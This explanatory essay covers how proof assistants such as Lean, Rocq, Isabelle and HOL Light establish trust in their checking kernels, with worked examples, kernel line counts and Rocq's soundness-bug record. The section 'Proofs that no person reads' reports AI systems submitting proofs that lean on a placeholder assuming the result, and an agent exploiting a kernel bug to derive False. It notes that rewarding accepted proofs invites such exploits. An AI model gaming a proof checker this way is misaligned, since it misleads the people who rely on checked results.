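# How proof-assistant communities establish trust in their own checking kernels

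## What a proof assistant checks and what has to be trusted

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs against fixed rules of logic. People, and lately AI systems, write the proofs in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known proof assistants. Mathematicians use them to check arguments too long or intricate to referee by hand, and engineers use them to prove that a compiler or cryptographic protocol meets its specification.

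A proof assistant lets a reader accept a proof without having to trust its author. In 2024 and 2025, more than fifty volunteers around the world, most of whom did not know each other well, worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. This involved about 22 million questions, far too many for any referee to check. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that contributors submitted their proofs in Lean and the organisers relied on Lean to reject invalid ones.

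A proof assistant shifts trust to its kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each proof. The kernel is a program that people wrote, so it could contain mistakes. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions a reader might have. The first is whether the file really is a derivation in the logic its author names. A machine can answer this, if the reader has grounds to believe the machine. The second is whether the formula at the end means what the author claims it means. Only a person can answer this, because it requires comparing the formula with an informal idea. Pollack assumed that the reader already believed the logic to be consistent, but that belief also needs justification.

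### One small theorem, from script to kernel

Take the claim that A and B together imply B and A. A Lean user could prove it with this proof script:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The remaining lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof rather than the proof itself. `intro h` assumes A ∧ B and names that assumption h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal B ∧ A into two smaller goals, and each `exact` line proves one of them.

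Lean parses this text and expands any abbreviations and custom notation in it. Then the elaborator, a large and untrusted part of the system, translates the result into a much simpler core language, as The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. It runs the tactics as it goes, and what comes out is a proof term, the complete low-level proof:

```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
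```

The same term serves as a beginner's example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*. Lean and Rocq both treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type. Checking a proof is then the same kind of job as the type checking in an ordinary programming language, where the compiler makes sure that a function meant to return a number does not return text. (Isabelle and HOL Light need no stored term. There a theorem is a value that only the kernel's own functions can construct.)

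The kernel checks the term from the inside out. The assumption h has type A ∧ B. `And.right` turns a proof of a conjunction into a proof of its second half, so `And.right h` has type B. `And.left` does the same for the first half, so `And.left h` has type A. `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions, in the order given, into a proof of their conjunction, here B ∧ A. The whole function therefore has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. The kernel compares this type with the statement on the first line and, since they match, adds `swap` to the environment, its record of accepted declarations.

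In larger proofs, the comparison is the hard part. Two expressions that are written differently, such as 2 + 2 and 4, can still count as equal once the kernel has computed them. Proof terms omit most of this equality reasoning. The blog post *What is a formal proof?* argues that a stored term is therefore only a compact set of instructions from which the checker reconstructs the real derivation as it runs. So a kernel for Lean or Rocq has to do a fair amount of computing, and it has more places for bugs than the small example suggests.

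If a faulty tactic puts the two halves in the wrong order, the term becomes `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`, which has type A ∧ B. The stated conclusion is B ∧ A, so the kernel rejects the term. An accidental bug in a tactic can only waste the user's time, however complicated the tactic is. For this reason, the Rocq Prover manual says users can load outside plugins without fearing bugs in them.

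A mistake in the *statement* is more serious. If the elaborator translates the first line incorrectly, the kernel receives a different theorem and may well accept a correct proof of it. The same can happen if an imported file has redefined the symbol ∧ to mean "or". The first line would look the same but would now claim that A or B implies B or A, which is also provable. The kernel cannot detect that the user meant something else.

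A theorem can also enter Lean's environment without passing through the kernel, because Lean's tactics are programs that can use low-level functions to add it directly. Bolan and colleagues guarded against this by replaying every declaration from scratch in a fresh kernel. Once the kernel has checked every proof, the remaining risk on the proof side is a fault in the kernel itself, which no later stage would catch.

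### Soundness, completeness and consistency

Write $L \vdash \varphi$ when the statement $\varphi$ follows from the axioms of a logic $L$ by its rules.

- A checker for $L$ is sound if it accepts a proof of $\varphi$ only when $L \vdash \varphi$.
- A checker for $L$ is complete if it accepts every correct proof in $L$.
- The logic $L$ is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, which in Lean means that it does not prove the proposition `False`.

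Soundness and completeness describe the program here, and consistency describes the logic. (Logicians also apply the first two words to a logic: it is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it proves whatever is true in all its models.)

A checker is incomplete if it rejects some valid proofs, which is mostly a nuisance. Lean's kernel is incomplete in this sense. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (van Doorn and Buzzard, 2019), van Doorn said that he had never run into such a case and that a user can always help the checker by spelling out a little more of the proof.

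Unsoundness is a different matter, because the damage does not stay where the bug is. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. If the kernel accepts 1 = 0, say, then the library's ordinary proof that 1 is not 0 turns this at once into a proof of `False`. After that, two lines are enough:

```
theorem bad : False := ...    -- whatever the faulty kernel let through
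theorem anything (R : Prop) : R := False.elim bad
```

`False.elim` is the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. R can be any proposition, so one accepted proof of `False` yields proofs of Fermat's last theorem, its negation, and the correctness of any program. The second line is valid, and a kernel with no bugs would also accept it, given the first.

A consistent logic can still prove some false statements, but *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that consistency is enough to rule this out for one important class of theorems. These are statements of the form "for every n, P(n)", where a finite computation settles each case. An example is "This program never enters a forbidden state", with n counting the steps. Suppose a logic strong enough to carry out such computations proved a false statement of this form. P(n) would then fail for some particular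 n, and the computation for that n would give a proof that it fails. The general theorem would give a proof that P(n) holds for the same n, so the logic would be inconsistent.

### The layers of trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to be a theorem. Some authors keep the phrase for the kernel alone, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) does, but the kernel rests on other things. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, itemises many of them. For a Lean proof the layers run roughly like this:

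- The axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and users can add others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean records which axioms each proof depends on, so that anyone can audit them. Unfinished proofs show up in the same record, under an axiom called `sorryAx` that can prove anything.
- The rules of inference. In Lean these include built-in shortcuts for whole numbers and text strings.
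- The kernel code, which should implement those rules and allow nothing else.
- The compiler that turned the kernel's source code into an executable. Some proofs drag in more: a user can have Lean compile and run a long calculation and take the answer as an axiom. That is fast, and it adds Lean's own compiler to the things a reader must trust.
- The runtime, meaning the support code that the kernel needs while it runs, such as a library for arithmetic on very large numbers.
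- The operating system.
- The hardware and its firmware. A list by the Lean developer Mario Carneiro, which the guide reproduces, extends for compiled programs to magnets on the hard drive and cosmic rays.
- The human reading of the statement.

Some of these layers deserve more worry than others. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in the computing platform would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that two independent platforms would make the same mistake. Millions of people test compilers and processors through everyday use, and anyone can rerun a proof on a different machine. A bug in the checking program itself is harder to rule out, because the same bug is present on every machine that runs the program.

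The last layer, and the easiest to forget, is the theorem statement itself. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of verification for cryptographic proof systems, counts theorem statements as part of the trusted computing base because a misstated theorem passes the kernel but establishes nothing. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) reports a case in which an AI system wrote the Lean proofs under a mathematician's direction. One definition required a solution to pass a test against every function in a certain class, but the class had shrunk to so few functions that a key statement held trivially. The code still compiled, and a human reader noticed the problem.

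According to Pollack, a reader needs to read only the outstanding assumptions, the final statement, and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. This is much shorter than the proof, since the reader can skip the intermediate lemmas, which the checker has verified. For `swap`, the reader needs to know what ∧ and → mean, while a theorem about fluid flow relies on many more definitions.

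A published result can also include claims that the kernel did not check. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean verified 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications. Programs outside Lean then extended these results to all 22 million possible implications, using the transitivity of implication and a symmetry between laws. That step is simple and surely right, but the 22 million figure depends on those programs as well as on the kernel.

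### Two questions: the logic and the program

Apart from their reading of the statement, users mostly have to trust that the logic is consistent and that the program implements it correctly. Together, these two conditions guarantee that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`, but neither guarantees it alone.

Either failure can easily occur without the other. Lean allows a user to declare `False` as an axiom, and Theorem Proving in Lean 4 does so in order to derive 1 = 0. The kernel applies its rules correctly, but the axioms it was given are inconsistent. The opposite failure, a fault in the kernel itself, happened in 2026. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent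 had used one of the three to derive `False` in two separate ways.

Trusting a logic and trusting a program that implements it require different evidence. The mathematical evidence for a logic consists of models in set theory, consistency proofs in stronger theories, and long use without a contradiction. This evidence is limited because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The evidence for the program comes from reading, testing and reimplementing it, as with any other program, and in a few cases from a proof about its code.

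Evidence that a checker implements its theory correctly does little to show that the theory is consistent, and the reverse is also true. If Lean's type theory were inconsistent, a second checker written independently in another language would correctly accept the same proof of `False`, because the proof would follow the rules. A flawless consistency proof for the theory, meanwhile, would not have prevented the bugs of 2026. Many loose claims about "verified" proof checkers come from confusing these two kinds of evidence.

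### Proofs that no person reads

Until recently, the person writing a proof provided a second safeguard alongside the kernel. That person usually understood the proof and had no wish to fool the checker. If they stumbled on a kernel bug, they would probably have noticed that the proof had become suspiciously easy.

AI systems have largely removed that safeguard. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smoothly forced fluid can develop infinite speeds in finite time, which settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the argument over 88 hours, and that the model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Reading the paper is no substitute for reading the Lean proof, because the two differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis,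 Circelli and Hansen (2026) found estimates that the paper and the Lean code state differently and prove by different routes. One estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function in the paper and five in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but object that it does not show the written argument is correct. Equally, a referee who approves the written argument has not checked the formal one, so trust in the formal proof rests mainly on the kernel.

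Human effort has shifted from writing proofs to checking statements. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalises a theorem behind a famous result in quantum complexity theory. Language-model agents wrote all the Lean code, and the human team, with one of the original theorem's authors, audited the top-level statement and its definitions down to Lean's primitives. This closely follows Pollack's division of labour, in which people check the statement and the kernel checks the proof, so it is only as reliable as the kernel.

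AI systems may also be more likely than human authors to submit proofs that exploit gaps in checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that threw out 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one model on one benchmark because they relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes this placeholder. A proof that exploited a kernel bug would leave no such trace, and training that rewards a system for accepted proofs gives it an incentive to find one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. Wrongly accepting a proof would matter even more under guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal to run AI systems only with a checked proof or certificate that they meet a safety specification.

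In 1979 the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process of reading, retelling and reusing it, whereas they can only accept a machine-checked proof on faith or reject it. Pollack replied in 1997 that the social process can work on the checker instead, since people who will never read the proof can still read, rewrite and test the program that checked it. When no one reads the proof, trust depends on this reply much more than it did in 1997, and the reply depends on the checker being small enough to read.

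## Small kernels: the de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

Proof assistants use one of two designs to limit how much code people have to read. Lean and Rocq store a complete proof for a short program to check, while HOL Light and Isabelle let only the rules of inference produce a theorem.

### Checking a finished proof

The first design goes back to Automath, a language for writing mathematics that the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn developed from the late 1960s. An Automath author wrote each proof as an expression with a type, and a program checked the types. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later named a criterion after de Bruijn, which a system meets by "satisfying the possibility of independent checking by a small program" (quoted in Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). They reasoned that a proof may run to several megabytes, but the checker can stay small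 because it only has to verify that every step follows one of a few logical rules. A reader who distrusts the system can write such a checker and trust that instead.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to build the smallest useful checker of this kind. Its job was to check proofs that a machine-language program is safe to run. In slightly modernised notation, their logic has two rules for implication:

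```
imp_intro : (Proof A → Proof B) → Proof (A ⇒ B)
imp_elim  : Proof (A ⇒ B) → Proof A → Proof B
```

`Proof A` is the type of proofs of A. `imp_elim` takes a proof of A ⇒ B and a proof of A, and returns a proof of B. `imp_intro` takes a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and returns a proof of A ⇒ B. Suppose someone wants to show that A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C together give A ⇒ C. They send the checker this term:

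```
fun (p : Proof (A ⇒ B)) (q : Proof (B ⇒ C)) =>
  imp_intro (fun (a : Proof A) => imp_elim q (imp_elim p a))
```

The checker starts with the innermost part. `imp_elim p a` has type `Proof B`, so `imp_elim q` can take it and return a `Proof C`. The inner function therefore turns proofs of A into proofs of C, and `imp_intro` converts that function into a proof of A ⇒ C.

A general checker needs very few rules for this. Färber (2021), in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, wrote one for a calculus that can hold proofs from many different proof assistants, and it has five typing rules. Two of them do most of the work:

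$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash t : \Pi x{:}A.\,B \qquad \Gamma \vdash u : A}{\Gamma \vdash t\,u : B[u/x]} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Gamma \vdash t : A \qquad \Gamma \vdash B : s \qquad A \sim B}{\Gamma \vdash t : B}$$

Here Γ lists the variables in use and their types. The left-hand rule covers applying a function $t$ to an argument $u$, as in both uses of `imp_elim` above. The right-hand rule lets the checker treat a term of type $A$ as a term of type $B$ if $B$ is a legitimate type and $A \sim B$, meaning that the two types compute to a common form. This rule is why a kernel for Lean or Rocq does so much computing.

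### Theorems that only the rules can make

The second design, LCF, came from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than a megabyte. Stored proofs soon filled the memory. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard their proofs. Paulson quotes Milner's colleague Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the start of a proof to make room for the rest.

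But if nobody keeps the proof, something else has to guarantee that there was one. Milner's answer was an abstract data type, which is a type whose values other code can use but cannot construct for itself. He designed the programming language ML for this purpose. A toy kernel in OCaml, a descendant of ML, could have this interface:

```
type thm
val assume : formula -> thm
val mp     : thm -> thm -> thm
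val disch  : formula -> thm -> thm
```

A value of type `thm` is a statement together with the assumptions it depends on, written Γ ⊢ B. The transitivity of implication now takes four steps:

1. `assume` makes three theorems: A ⇒ B ⊢ A ⇒ B, then B ⇒ C ⊢ B ⇒ C, and finally A ⊢ A.
2. `mp` combines the first with A ⊢ A and returns A ⇒ B, A ⊢ B.
3. `mp` combines B ⇒ C ⊢ B ⇒ C with that result and returns A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C, A ⊢ C.
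4. `disch` moves A across the turnstile and returns A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C ⊢ A ⇒ C.

Inside the kernel, `mp` is a couple of lines of code:

```
let mp (Thm (g, Imp (a, b))) (Thm (d, a')) =
  if a = a' then Thm (union g d, b) else failwith "mp"
```

If a faulty tactic calls `mp` on two theorems that do not fit together, the call fails. If it tries to skip the rules and write `Thm ([], False)` directly, the program does not compile, because OCaml hides the constructor `Thm` from all code outside the kernel. The intermediate theorems can vanish from memory as soon as the next step has used them. (HOL Light really has ten primitive rules, mostly about equality, and derives the equivalents of `mp` and `disch` from those.)

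A sceptic has to trust different things in the two designs. An LCF system delivers no certificate, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel and the type system of the language it is written in. This is why Paulson, who wrote the original Isabelle, calls the LCF design an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion rather than a way of meeting it. Others use the term more loosely. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) requires only that a small checker guarantee the mathematics, and HOL meets that definition without storing any proofs.

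Storing the proof also lets the checker run outside the program that produced it. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), HOL Light users write their proof scripts as OCaml code and run them in the same OCaml session as the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, regards this mixing as a weakness. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), he argues that an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel should check proofs in its own process, which proof terms make possible. The course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that neither design is automatically sound, since a wrong line in `mp` would break soundness just as a wrong typing rule would.

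### How many lines

"Small" usually means few lines of code, a measure Appel and colleagues called crude but better than none. They cited a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. Kernel authors are more careful than those browsers' developers were, but the figure suggests why a difference of a few thousand lines might matter.

The counts below come from four sources. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes HOL Light, and Appel and colleagues measured their own checker. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives a figure for Lean's kernel. The remaining counts are from the Lean community's chat forum, where Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked how much code he was trusting. Floris van Doorn replied with rough estimates and warned that some might be wrong.

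| Program | Lines | Source | Not in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | about 400 | *Developments in Formal Proofs*, 2014 | OCaml's compiler and runtime, the parser and printer |
| Appel's checker | 2,668 | Appel and colleagues, 2003 | the C compiler, the operating system, the processor |
| nanoda and lean4lean, separate checkers for Lean | 6,000–8,000 each | van Doorn in Dvořák, 2025 | their compilers and large-number libraries |
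| Lean's kernel | about 5,000 | *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, 2026 | the C++ compiler, the large-number library |
| Lean's kernel | about 20,000 | van Doorn in Dvořák, 2025 | the C++ compiler |

The two figures for Lean differ by a factor of four. Van Doorn said that the line between the kernel and the rest of Lean is not sharp, and that nobody designed the kernel to be as small as possible, so the two writers probably drew the kernel's boundary in different places. Rocq's kernel is also many times the size of HOL Light's. Metamath, an older system, is at the small end. Its verifier does little more than substitute expressions for variables and compare the results, and a working one fits in a few hundred lines of Python.

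The size of Appel's checker depends heavily on what is counted. The part that checks types and compares terms is 167 lines of C. The whole program is 803 lines, more than half of which is a parser. The published total also includes 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions, most of which describe how the Sparc processor decodes and executes instructions. A reader has to trust these too, because they give the claim "this program is safe" its meaning. HOL Light's 400 lines include no such description because its users write their own definitions later. Trusting a theorem about Sparc programs in HOL Light would therefore require reading far more than 400 lines.

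Appel's checker includes a parser so that people don't have to read the axioms and definitions as a graph of 22,270 nodes. The team also rewrote the specification by hand to make every type explicit, including those a computer could infer, which added only 124 lines. Trusting a type-inference program instead would have added about 5,000 lines. Using that program once to fill in the missing types for people to read would have expanded the specification from 1,700 lines to 11,000.

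### Why kernels grow

*Type Checking in Lean 4* adopts Adam Chlipala's version of the de Bruijn criterion, under which the core language should be about as complex as a formal foundation such as ZF set theory. The core languages of Lean and Rocq have become somewhat more complex than that. Their developers had reasons for each addition, but each one gave the kernel something new to check.

Arithmetic is the easiest addition to justify. Logic textbooks build 3 as the successor of the successor of the successor of zero, which is hopeless for a 32-bit machine instruction. Binary notation is better, but each such number would still need 32 operators. Appel and colleagues instead let the checker do sums itself, so that a fact such as 456 + 25 = 481 takes constant space. That added 55 lines to the program and saved what would have been millions of lines of axioms. In return the program has to get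 every edge case right. Their numbers stop at $2^{32}-1$ but their logic's numbers do not, so a checker that let sums wrap around would prove that $(2^{32}-1)+1=0$. Their axiom for division states that the quotient $Q$ of $M$ by $N$ satisfies

$$M \ge N \cdot Q \quad\text{and not}\quad M \ge N \cdot (1 + Q).$$

If $N$ is 0, this becomes $M \ge 0$ and not $M \ge 0$, so accepting one division by zero would be enough to prove anything. Lean's kernel calls a separate library to handle whole numbers of any size. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) still counted that library among the most likely places for a remaining bug.

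Inductive types are a larger addition. A user defines one by listing the ways to build its members: a natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. From this list the kernel generates a recursor, a single principle that covers both proof by induction and definition by recursion. Lean users define almost all their data this way, and many logical connectives too. Lean's reference manual explains that each new inductive type extends the core logic instead of being encoded in something already there. This is why the kernel has to reject dangerous declarations such as this one:

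```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

Any member b of `Bad` contains a function of type `Bad → False`, and applying that function to b proves `False`. This procedure defines a function f of type `Bad → False`, so `mk f` is a member of `Bad`, and `f (mk f)` proves `False`. To prevent this, the kernel checks that a type never appears as an input to a function stored in its own constructors. The rule also restricts harmless programs. The developers of Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, wanted a type that breaks the rule, and Lean allows them to use the type only in code marked unsafe, which no proof can refer to.

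Nested inductive types put one type inside another, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Users like this because everything they know about lists also applies to lists of trees. In *nested inductives in the kernel*, Breitner (2024) reads the source code and finds that the kernel first makes a copy of the list type, called something like `ListTree`. It checks `Tree` and `ListTree` together as ordinary inductive types, generates their recursors, and then replaces the copy with `List Tree` wherever it appears, so the copy is not visible outside the kernel.

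This back-and-forth worried people who knew the code. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in October 2024 that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list (forum thread, Breitner (2024), in *kernel extension*). Arthur Adjedj, another contributor to the kernel, agreed and added that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated. In July 2026 a bug did turn up in the translation of nested types. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, one of the checks that followed requires a type to appear inside its own declaration only with the parameters and universe levels that the declaration gave it.

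A type of all types, including itself, leads to a contradiction much like that of the set of all sets, so Lean has a hierarchy of universes, each a member of the next. A definition can leave its universe level as a variable, so the library needs only one definition of list rather than one for each level. The kernel therefore has to compare expressions that contain level variables, for instance to decide whether $u \le \max(u, v)$ for all $u$ and $v$. It also has to check that no constructor stores a value whose type is in a universe too high for the type being defined.

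Recursive functions that don't terminate can make a system inconsistent. If a system accepted the definition $f(n) = f(n) + 1$, subtracting $f(n)$ from both sides would give 0 = 1. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive definitions directly, which suits users who think of them as programs, so it has to check that each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the input. Lean's elaborator instead translates recursive functions into uses of the recursors that the kernel already has. A mistake in Lean's termination analysis should produce a term that the kernel rejects, whereas the same mistake in Rocq could let through a proof of `False`.

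Rocq's kernel also includes a module system. Modules let a user develop a theory once, such as the theory of ordered sets, and then apply it to numbers, words or anything else with an order. The kernel has to check that each structure supplies everything the theory requires, with matching types, and it has to substitute the new definitions correctly throughout. Lean's kernel has no such module system, and its users pass these structures as ordinary arguments.

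### Does it have to be in the kernel?

Paulson (2026) objected to all this in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written a few days after the news of the July bug. He argued that Isabelle and the HOL systems start from a handful of axioms and derive much of what Lean and Rocq build into their kernels. He took his slogan from Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has all the advantages of theft over honest toil.

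The even numbers give a simple example of honest toil. They are the smallest set that contains 0 and also contains $n+2$ whenever it contains $n$. To construct that set, define an operator on sets,

$$F(S) = \{0\} \cup \{\,n+2 : n \in S\,\},$$

and take the intersection of every set $S$ for which $F(S) \subseteq S$. The operator is monotone, which means that enlarging $S$ can only enlarge $F(S)$. It follows that the intersection is the least fixed point of $F$. Induction comes for free, because any other set closed under the two rules must contain the intersection. Everything here is an ordinary theorem of set theory, and the kernel never learns that inductive definitions exist.

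This construction fails for the dangerous type `Bad` because it requires a proof that the type's operator is monotone, and the operator for `Bad` is not. It takes a set $X$ to the set of functions from $X$ to the empty set. There is exactly one such function when $X$ is empty and none otherwise, so enlarging $X$ can shrink the result. Lean relies on kernel code for the same protection. Isabelle treats recursive functions similarly. It requires a well-founded relation, one with no infinite descending chains, under which every recursive call goes downwards, and no such relation exists for $f(n) = f(n)+1$. A bug in Isabelle's code for these definitions would waste someone's time, but it could not produce a false theorem unless the kernel was also at fault.

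Paulson blamed proof objects for the difference. Storing them, he wrote, is like towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the towing caused the breakdown and the spare does not start either. He admitted he did not know exactly why dependent type theories, such as those of Lean and Rocq, could not derive more from fewer primitives. In the 1980s he had derived a wide range of recursive functions inside one such theory, but a later paper cited him for having *extended* the theory with recursion.

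There is a fairly good explanation for the link he noticed. Deriving everything from a few axioms makes proofs very long. That hardly matters in HOL Light, which discards each step once it is done, but a system that stores its proofs must keep them from becoming absurdly large, as one participant in a Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post pointed out. Kernel computation keeps them short because the proof can omit calculation steps that the checker will perform anyway.

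Because Lean's kernel treats 2 + 2 and 4 as equal, users can apply a theorem about lists of length 4 directly to a list of length 2 + 2. If 2 + 2 = 4 were only a proved theorem, they would have to invoke it every time they needed to move from one type to the other.

Lean's history suggests that moving features out of the kernel does reduce speed. Lean 3, the previous version, translated mutual and nested types into simpler ones outside the kernel. In the 2024 thread, Adjedj thought performance was probably the main reason for moving this work inside. Mario Carneiro recalled the old translation as buggy and incomplete, although a bug there could not have made Lean unsound. He said he would love to see nested types leave the kernel again. But he warned against one proposal to do this by adding computation rules after the fact, because the wrong rules can make the checker loop forever.

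In the summer of 2026, Breitner tried something much closer to Paulson's ideal. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes how he asked the AI model Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified every step inside a small LCF-style core for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it also had to prove that the old and new versions denoted the same set. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use. Much of the time went on tracking the set-theoretic statements. More went on working out types again, because knowing which set a function call's value belongs to does not prove that the argument was a legitimate input. Breitner called such extra work a "certification tax" and gave up the approach.

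One by-product of the experiment survived, a tool that constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones and proves the equations that the type's recursor should satisfy. So Paulson was right that the construction is possible, though laborious, even for Lean's unusually rich types. The failed experiment is weaker evidence against him than it may seem, because it measured the overhead of translating an existing type theory step by step into another logic. Isabelle's users avoid that overhead because their libraries use the simpler logic from the start. Breitner found that Lean cannot become such a system now without that overhead.

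Evidence against the charge that stored proofs are useless came two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught every one. Lean's developers have been moving closer to Paulson's view on kernel size, though. De Moura announced that by October 2026 Adjedj was carrying out a plan to renovate the kernel and also writing even simpler kernels.

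### Metamath Zero

Carneiro had already gone further than this in his own system, Metamath Zero, which he introduced in *Metamath Zero* (2019). Its main goal is to keep both the logic and the program simple, provided that checking stays fast. The logic is essentially first-order logic with several sorts of object. The verifier checks a compact binary proof in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. When the paper appeared, Metamath Zero held the record for checking Metamath's main library, set.mm, at under 200 milliseconds. That library develops mathematics from ZFC set theory and includes 71 theorems from a well-known list of 100 targets for formalisation.

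The design separates the people who produce proofs from those who have to believe them. Producers can use any tactics or outside solvers they like, as long as the result is a self-contained file that the verifier can check alone. This follows the de Bruijn criterion and leaves the checker as little as possible to work out. As a result, the producer's tools have to spell out reasoning that Lean's kernel would do by computation.

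Carneiro's project also uses a stricter measure of size than most. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) applies "minimal" to everything a reader must trust to get to a verifier that can verify itself, including the executable file and the statement of the theorem that the executable is correct. As with Appel's count of 2,668 lines, a long specification adds to the total as well as a long program.

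*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a platform for logic courses that uses a Metamath Zero verifier, which the platform's developers consider small enough for one person to understand and audit in full. The platform has to support many logical systems because courses differ in their symbols and rules. Adding a system means writing down its symbols and axioms as data, without changing the trusted program.

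## The record of soundness bugs in kernels

Small kernels have had soundness bugs too, but they are hard to count because most projects do not keep a full public list. Rocq's developers keep one, which covers the critical bugs they know of since version 8.0, released in 2004.

### Rocq's list

The edition for version 8.20 (2024), Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, has 56 entries. The developers had fixed 49 of these bugs and left six open, and they judged that one more, also fixed, was probably never exploitable. That comes to nearly three a year, well above an often repeated estimate of one a year. The 49 fixed bugs break down like this:

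| Component | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fast evaluation | 19 | Constructors could collide in a type with more than 256 of them |
| Universes | 7 | The kernel simplified the level Set+2 to Set+1 |
| Typing rules, including termination | 6 | A substitution was missing in the body of a local definition |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | An axiom about the real numbers contradicted an optional setting of the logic |
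| Modules | 5 | Compiled files left out some universe constraints |
| Primitive projections (direct access to a record's fields) | 3 | The termination check skipped some arguments |
| Other | 3 | Rocq did not properly check the data in compiled files when loading them |

Nearly two fifths of the bugs are in Rocq's fast evaluation code, which the kernel can use to compare expressions quickly by translating them into bytecode or native machine code. Many of these bugs are ordinary low-level programming mistakes, such as buffer overflows and faulty 31-bit arithmetic. In one case, the translation to OCaml could turn two different Rocq names into the same OCaml name, which led the kernel to treat True and False as equal. Coqchk, a separate checking program that comes with Rocq, includes neither the bytecode nor the native evaluator.

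Some conflicts with library axioms were flaws in the logic rather than its implementation. For instance, Rocq's termination check turned out to be inconsistent with propositional extensionality, an axiom that makes any two equivalent propositions equal.

Bugs could survive for years in a widely used proof assistant. On 23 May 2006, a developer made the universe levels of inductive types more flexible, which introduced two critical bugs. The developers fixed one in October 2011 and the other in January 2014.

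Enrico Tassi found the missing universe constraints in 2014 by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large body of formalised algebra. The developers noted that a user could have exploited this bug by mistake. Paulson wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no independent checker that had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Coqchk did detect one here, although it is not very independent because it comes from the same developers as the kernel.

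The list predates two bugs that came to light in August 2026, both in the guard checker, the part of Rocq's kernel that checks that recursive definitions terminate. Red Hat (2026) logged one that involves functions that are defined together and can call one another. The guard checker must identify which parameters stay the same throughout the recursion. It checked each function's calls to itself but not its calls to the other functions, so it could treat a growing parameter as fixed. Rocq would then accept a definition that never terminates, with the same result as the equation $f(n) = f(n) + 1$ above.

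OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* describes the other bug. The guard checker uses a tree to record where the smaller parts of a piece of data are. Moving data from one type to another along an equality can change this tree, and the checker did not check the changed version.

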